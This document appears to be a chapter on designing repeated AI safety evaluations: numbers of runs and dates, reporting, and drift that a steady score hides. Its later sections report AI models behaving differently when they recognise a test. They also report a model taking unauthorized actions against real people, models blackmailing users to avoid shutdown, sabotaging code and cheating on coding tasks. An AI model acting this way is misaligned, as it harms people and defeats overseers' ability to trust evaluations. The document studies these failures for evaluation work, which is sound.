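*The Dice Roll Method*, the study of brands that chatbots recommend, shows how a standard number of runs can go wrong. Its first version recommended fixed numbers of runs, but the reliability figures behind them came from synthetic data, and the second version withdrew them. It now recommends calculating the number from a pilot. To reach a generalizability coefficient of 0.8,

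number of runs = 4 × run variance / variance between questions

Across 250 different questions, one or two runs were enough because the questions led to very different numbers of brands. For five versions of a single question, the coefficient with five runs was 0.27, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. At 0.27, a stable score would need 54 runs. At 0.52 it would need about 19, and at 0 no number of runs would be enough.

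This rule gives the number of runs needed to tell questions apart, not to detect drift. Larsen's advice on answers per prompt is for a third purpose, labeling each prompt correctly. A team that follows only the overall score can often use one run per item and test on more dates instead.

The number of dates needed also varies widely with the size of the occasion effect. In the hypothetical test, with one run per item, an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop requires five dates on each side of the comparison if there is no occasion effect, seven if the effect has a standard deviation of one point, and 21 if the standard deviation is three points.

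Even these numbers are based on the assumption that ordinary days differ a little from one another. If an unusual state is present a sixth of the time, like the Opus 5 episode in Vasilyev's study, four widely spaced dates have a 48% chance of missing it, and ten dates have a 16% chance. A pilot that misses the state will make the test look more stable than it is.

### A pilot before the first real comparison

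Messing suggests at least 30 items, three wordings and five repeats, or about 450 calls, for usable estimates of the main variance components. Estimating disagreement between judges also requires a second judge on part of the data. The plan does not include testing on different dates, which testers of a changing service have to add.

Dates also need more items than wordings and judges do. With 60 items, two runs and ten dates, the estimate of σ²o in the invented test would be zero or negative about two times in five, compared with one time in five for all 200 items. A pilot can therefore try out wordings and judges on a small sample, but it should use the whole test to measure differences between dates. For a 200-item test, a reasonable procedure is as follows:

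1. *Decide what the score is for.* The testers write down the smallest drop that would make them act. They also decide which prompts, judges and dates they would accept as equivalent, and whether their claim covers only these items or harmful requests in general.
2. *Compare wordings on one day.* They choose about 60 items from all the hazard categories, including some that the model refuses only part of the time. The model answers each item twice with each of three prompt wordings, for 360 answers.
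3. *Run the whole test on about ten dates.* The model answers every item twice on each date, for 4,000 answers. The dates are spread over two months, as in the multi-day null test described earlier, and fall at different hours and on different weekdays. The testers keep the model version and settings fixed and run an open reference model on the same dates.
4. *Check that the repeated runs are real.* In Anand's study, the service that passed on the requests returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeated ratings, which made the run noise look like zero. The response identifiers revealed the problem. The testers should also count empty and failed answers on each date.
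5. *Label everything together.* After the last date, at least two judges from different companies label all the answers in random order, without seeing the dates. Each judge labels a small sample twice, and people label some of the answers on which the judges disagree.
6. *Choose the design.* The testers estimate the components with their intervals and calculate the minimum detectable change for several designs. They repeat the calculation with a value of σ²o near the upper end of its interval. If the design still detects the drop from the first step, it has a margin of safety. If not, they need more dates or a more modest claim.

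The ten dates also serve as the baseline for later comparisons. If the refusal rate changes substantially, the testers need to estimate the run noise again. When a new date involves no known change, they can include it in the estimate of σ²o, which becomes more reliable over the first year.

Spreading the dates over different hours and weekdays is a precaution, since the evidence for a regular daily rhythm is weak. Ten dates are too few to measure one, but spreading them out keeps testers from accidentally taking all their scores under the same conditions. A team that always tests on Monday mornings can compare one Monday with another, but it cannot tell whether its results hold for the rest of the week.

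### What to report with a score

Many published evaluations leave out information that readers need to assess a difference in scores. Anand examined papers that used language models to compare systems and found that only about one in five stated whether the authors had repeated the evaluation, and fewer than two in five named a fixed version of the judge.

Messing's checklist for any published evaluation includes the exact prompts, the model version and provider, the date, the temperature, the number of repeats and the scoring method. More thorough reports add the serving software, the prompt wordings tried, the variance components and the reason for the chosen design. For repeated safety tests, readers also need to know how many dates the tests were run on and at what times, the judge's version and instructions, and how many answers were missing.

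The report should give the number of failures, the number of trials and what counts as one trial. Kaur shows why with Anthropic's published results for Claude 2. The model gave a response worse than a standard refusal for four of 328 prompts. But it answered each prompt five times, and the results do not show how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt but not per response, which is the rate that applies to a user who receives a single response.

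Equal scores can differ greatly in precision, so the standard error and the minimum detectable change belong next to the score. For the invented test, the main result could read: "The model refused 94% of 200 fixed requests, averaged over four dates with one run each. The standard error, including variation between dates, is 1.0 point. A difference of 2.7 points from another four-date average would be significant at the 5% level, and a true change of 3.8 points would have an 80% chance of being detected."

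## Changes in behavior that a stable score can miss

A carefully planned test can have a standard error of one point, and its score can stay within that range for months while the model's behavior changes. Opposite changes may cancel out in the average. The developer may have trained the model on the test items, or the model may have become better at telling when it is being tested.

### Opposite changes that cancel out

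Suppose an update makes a model refuse ten requests about fraud that it used to answer every time, and answer ten requests about poisons that it used to refuse every time. The overall refusal rate on the invented 200-item test stays the same, so repeating the test more times or on more dates would not reveal the update in that rate.

The item×occasion variance does reveal it. When the overall score is steady, the update's contribution to this variance is half the average squared change in the items' refusal probabilities. Twenty items changed by 1 and the other 180 did not change, so the update adds

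(20 × 1²) / (2 × 200) = 0.05

and σ²io rises from 0.004 to 0.054. If each of the 20 probabilities had changed by only 50 percentage points, the update would have added 0.0125.

Testers who have only one run per item on each date can instead count how many labels changed. In the invented test, about 22 of the 200 labels would differ between two days if the model were unchanged, compared with about 41 after this update. The paired test described earlier would not detect the update because it compares the number of changes in each direction, and those numbers are about equal here.

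Separate scores for fraud and poisons would also show the change. If each category has 17 items, its score moves by 59 points. Category scores would not show changes that cancel within a category. Testers also have to read the answers to find out whether the model has become more dangerous, because the average gives a request about fraud the same weight as one about poisons.

Many changed answers can also be noise between runs. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, sent GPT-5.6 Luna identical questions about moral dilemmas 3 to 14 days apart. Of 5,251 pairs of answers, 755 differed, but the model's average position moved by only 0.0007 on a scale from −1 to +1. The lag method suggests that these differences were mostly noise, since they did not become more common with a longer gap: 17% of the answers differed after about three days and 14% after about two weeks.

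### A pinned model that changed in some ways and not in others

A single score can also combine several tendencies that change separately. Huang studied why language models often answer "no" both when asked whether they approve of an action and when asked whether they oppose it. A model may be reluctant to endorse anything, or it may favor the word "no" or whichever option comes last. To separate these effects, Huang independently varied the question, the answer labels and their order in 1.35 million trials with ten models.

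A steady total can hide a change, as it did for GPT-5.6 Luna. The usual measure of bias was −0.08, −0.07 and −0.09 with reasoning effort set to none, low and high, while the model's preference for giving an affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.32 to 0.22. Huang measured this preference with neutral labels such as A and B. But its size depends on the wording. When Huang rephrased the whole question instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose", the preference with reasoning effort set to none fell from 0.42 to 0.13, which was not distinguishable from zero.

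The study's supplement compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, when Huang put the same questions to it through the same software, with 768 matched trials. Anthropic documents that it does not update the weights or configuration behind this model name.

| Measure | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the order of the options, reasoning off | −0.176 | −0.091 |
| Effect of replacing "approve" with "oppose", reasoning off | −0.273 | −0.273 |
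| Share of answers that used reasoning, low effort | 59% | 0% |
| Two dilemmas about veterinary medicine | answered | refused |

A team that tracked only the second measure would have reported no change to three decimal places, but that measure may have stayed the same because two changes canceled out. Huang's main analysis splits the effect of the verb into a part due to the order of the options and a part due to the answer words. If the supplement's measures follow the same split, the answer-word part must have grown by about as much as the option-order part shrank.

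The estimate for the order effect is rough because it comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons gave similar drops of 41% to 48%. Huang calls the change drift, but data from two dates cannot show whether it lasted. The data also do not identify which part of the service changed. A new classifier could explain the refusals, as Anthropic's documentation says the serving layer, including safety classifiers and sampling code, can change and produce "minor differences".

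The change in reasoning is a particular problem for repeated tests because a log of the settings would not have shown it. Huang requested low effort on both dates, yet the model reasoned in more than half of the June answers and in none of the August ones. Testers should therefore record how much the model actually reasons, especially since reasoning hid most of the drift in Kaplan's study.

### When the test items become familiar

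People often do better the second time they take a test because they remember some questions or are used to the format. Psychologists call this a *practice effect*. A model with fixed weights and no memory keeps nothing from an earlier session, so any practice has to happen during training. Published items can end up in the training data, and developers who see which items a model fails can train it on them. The score then improves more than the model's behavior does, or stays level while its behavior on other requests gets worse.

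The training examples do not have to be copies of the test items. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

New scenarios can also reveal problems that the old ones do not cover. In 2025, researchers reported experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure in newer models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Rerunning only the blackmail scenarios would probably not have uncovered them.

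#### Parallel forms and held-back items

*Parallel forms* are versions of a test that measure the same thing at the same difficulty with different items. Testers can approximate them by writing 400 items to the same specification and splitting them at random into two forms of 200. They use form A regularly, hold back form B, and later run both on the same day. If training has made the model familiar with form A, it should do better on A than on B.

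A random split still leaves some difference in difficulty between the forms. For a model that refuses 90% of the requests, with 200 items per form and one run per item, the standard error of the difference between the forms is √(2 × 0.09/200) = 3.0 points. The gap has to reach 5.9 points to be significant at the 5% level. Occasion effects largely cancel because both forms are run on the same day.

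On a commercial service, a held-back form loses much of its value after its first use, because the provider receives the items and may store them. Testers could use a new form on every date, but this makes comparisons between dates less precise. At a refusal rate of 90%, differences between items account for about 0.036 of the invented test's total variance of 0.09. Using a new form therefore raises the minimum detectable change from 5.3 to 6.5 points with one run per item. Even with unlimited runs, the minimum rises from 3.0 to 4.8 points, because more runs do not make the two forms equally hard.

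Huang's results give a rough idea of how much precision is lost by using new dilemmas instead of repeating the same ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect of the answer words was −0.404 on the original dilemmas and −0.489 on ten new ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.218 to +0.053, so the effect may be much stronger or slightly weaker on the new dilemmas. When Huang repeated identical prompts with the same model four weeks apart, the interval for the change in the model's average position was only 0.024 wide. The interval for the new dilemmas is about 11 times as wide, although the two intervals concern different measures.

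A reasonable compromise is to use 100 permanent items and 100 new ones on each date, all drawn at random from one pool. The permanent items give a more precise comparison over time, and a growing gap between scores on the two halves suggests that the model has become familiar with the permanent ones.

### When the model recognizes the test

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test than it does with real users. If r is the share of test conversations in which it recognizes the test, then

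measured failure rate = r × (failure rate when it recognizes the test) + (1 − r) × (failure rate when it does not)

Suppose a model never fails when it recognizes a test. In March it recognizes 20% of the test conversations as tests and fails in 10% of the others, so the measured failure rate is 0.8 × 10% = 8%. In June it recognizes 80% and fails in 40% of the others, so the rate is 0.2 × 40% = 8%. The score is unchanged, although the model now fails four times as often when it does not recognize a test.

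The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, encountered this problem in 2026 when Claude Mythos 5, during a security test, took actions against real people that its task did not allow. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the institute's follow-up study of why this happened and whether other models would do the same. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), includes a test of eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 carried out a serious unauthorized action in 60% of samples, while later Claude models did so in 1% or fewer.

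The later models also recognized the test much more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of its samples. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently credit the lower failure rates to better alignment, because better recognition could also explain them.

Evidence is mixed on how much it matters whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced behavioral test results. But Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not their output stated that they were being tested. A model's output is also an incomplete measure of what it recognizes. When the AISI researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the task was for, 45% of its answers identified the task as an alignment test,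 though the question may have suggested the idea.

Recognizing a test can also raise a model's failure rate. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may take fewer precautions because it expects no real harm. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its samples that its tool results were made up, and it took the unauthorized action in 32%. These figures don't show how it would have behaved in a setting it believed was real.

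Two models can both have a failure rate of zero for different reasons. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 completed the unauthorized action in any sample. GPT-5.5's reasoning mainly mentioned practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's mainly described the action as harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 might well fail more often where the obstacles are smaller. An update could therefore switch a model from one reason to the other while its score stayed at zero.

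Testers who follow a model over time can report how often it mentions being tested alongside its failure rate on each date. Comparing failures in conversations with and without such remarks is less useful, because the two groups may contain different scenarios. A better method is to run a more realistic version of the same scenarios and see whether the failure rate rises. UK AISI built a tool that imitates a coding assistant inside an AI company, and models using this setup considered whether they were being tested much less often than in the standard one. But in a later evaluation, all the models UK AISI tested could still reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked to.

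### Systems that learn or remember

A system that changes its own weights as people use it does not stay the same between deliberate updates, which violates an assumption of repeated testing. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford AIGI, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant whose users sometimes object to a refusal. Many of them have legitimate reasons, so the assistant learns that it should usually comply when users object, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less. Because the change is gradual, evaluators have no release date to test before and after. The test conversations can also become training data and teach the assistant to pass the test.

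According to the post, learning of this kind had not reached frontier models at scale as of January 2026. With memory, by contrast, the weights stay fixed and the system looks up notes from earlier conversations. An operator can delete a harmful note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful behavior from the weights.

Tests can miss changes caused by a model's memory of past conversations, because testers usually start with an empty memory. Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests from the 5% of users whose saved conversations have made it more compliant, and 94% from everyone else, including new users. Its average over all users is 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 60% = 92.3%. A test with an empty memory would give 94% on every date, however many users had such conversations saved.

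Several quantities remain measurable:

- *The behavior of a saved copy.* A developer can save the system's complete state and restore it before every item, so that no answer influences the next. The copy does not change, so testers can rerun it, estimate run noise and perform a null test.
- *The change from one saved copy to the next.* Testers can put the same items to copies from different weeks and plot the scores on a control chart. If refusals fall by half a point a month and the minimum is 92%, a score of 94% remains acceptable for about four months, less an allowance for error.
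- *The effect of different histories.* Testers can give the same items to many copies with different saved conversations and treat the history as a facet. The results show the average refusal rate and also how much worse it is for some users than for others.

Outsiders usually cannot save a copy of a commercial system, but they can create accounts and give each one a scripted history. Regulators could require more. Oxford AIGI suggests logging what a system has learned and limiting how far it may move from its tested state before it needs a new evaluation. It also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact, but notes that the tools for this do not exist yet.

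### Reliability and validity

A score is *reliable* if repeating the measurement would give nearly the same result. A conclusion from a score is *valid* if the evidence supports it. "The model refused 94% of these 200 requests" needs much less evidence than "the model is safe to release".

Low reliability limits validity. In classical test theory, a test's correlation with the behavior it should predict cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.25 cannot correlate above 0.5. But high reliability does not guarantee validity. A judge that always misses the same kind of harmful answer gives very repeatable scores, and a model that always recognizes a test can also produce them.

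In the AISI investigation, six of seven models often went ahead with actions that, when asked directly, they said would harm real people. A questionnaire about harm would have given these models consistently good scores that did not predict their behavior. The gap between their answers and actions depended partly on the question, since it was clear in only three models when the question was simply whether the person affected was real.

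To check validity, testers have to compare scores with behavior outside the test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that its existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new evaluations. Running the old evaluations more times would only have given more precise measurements of the behavior they already covered.
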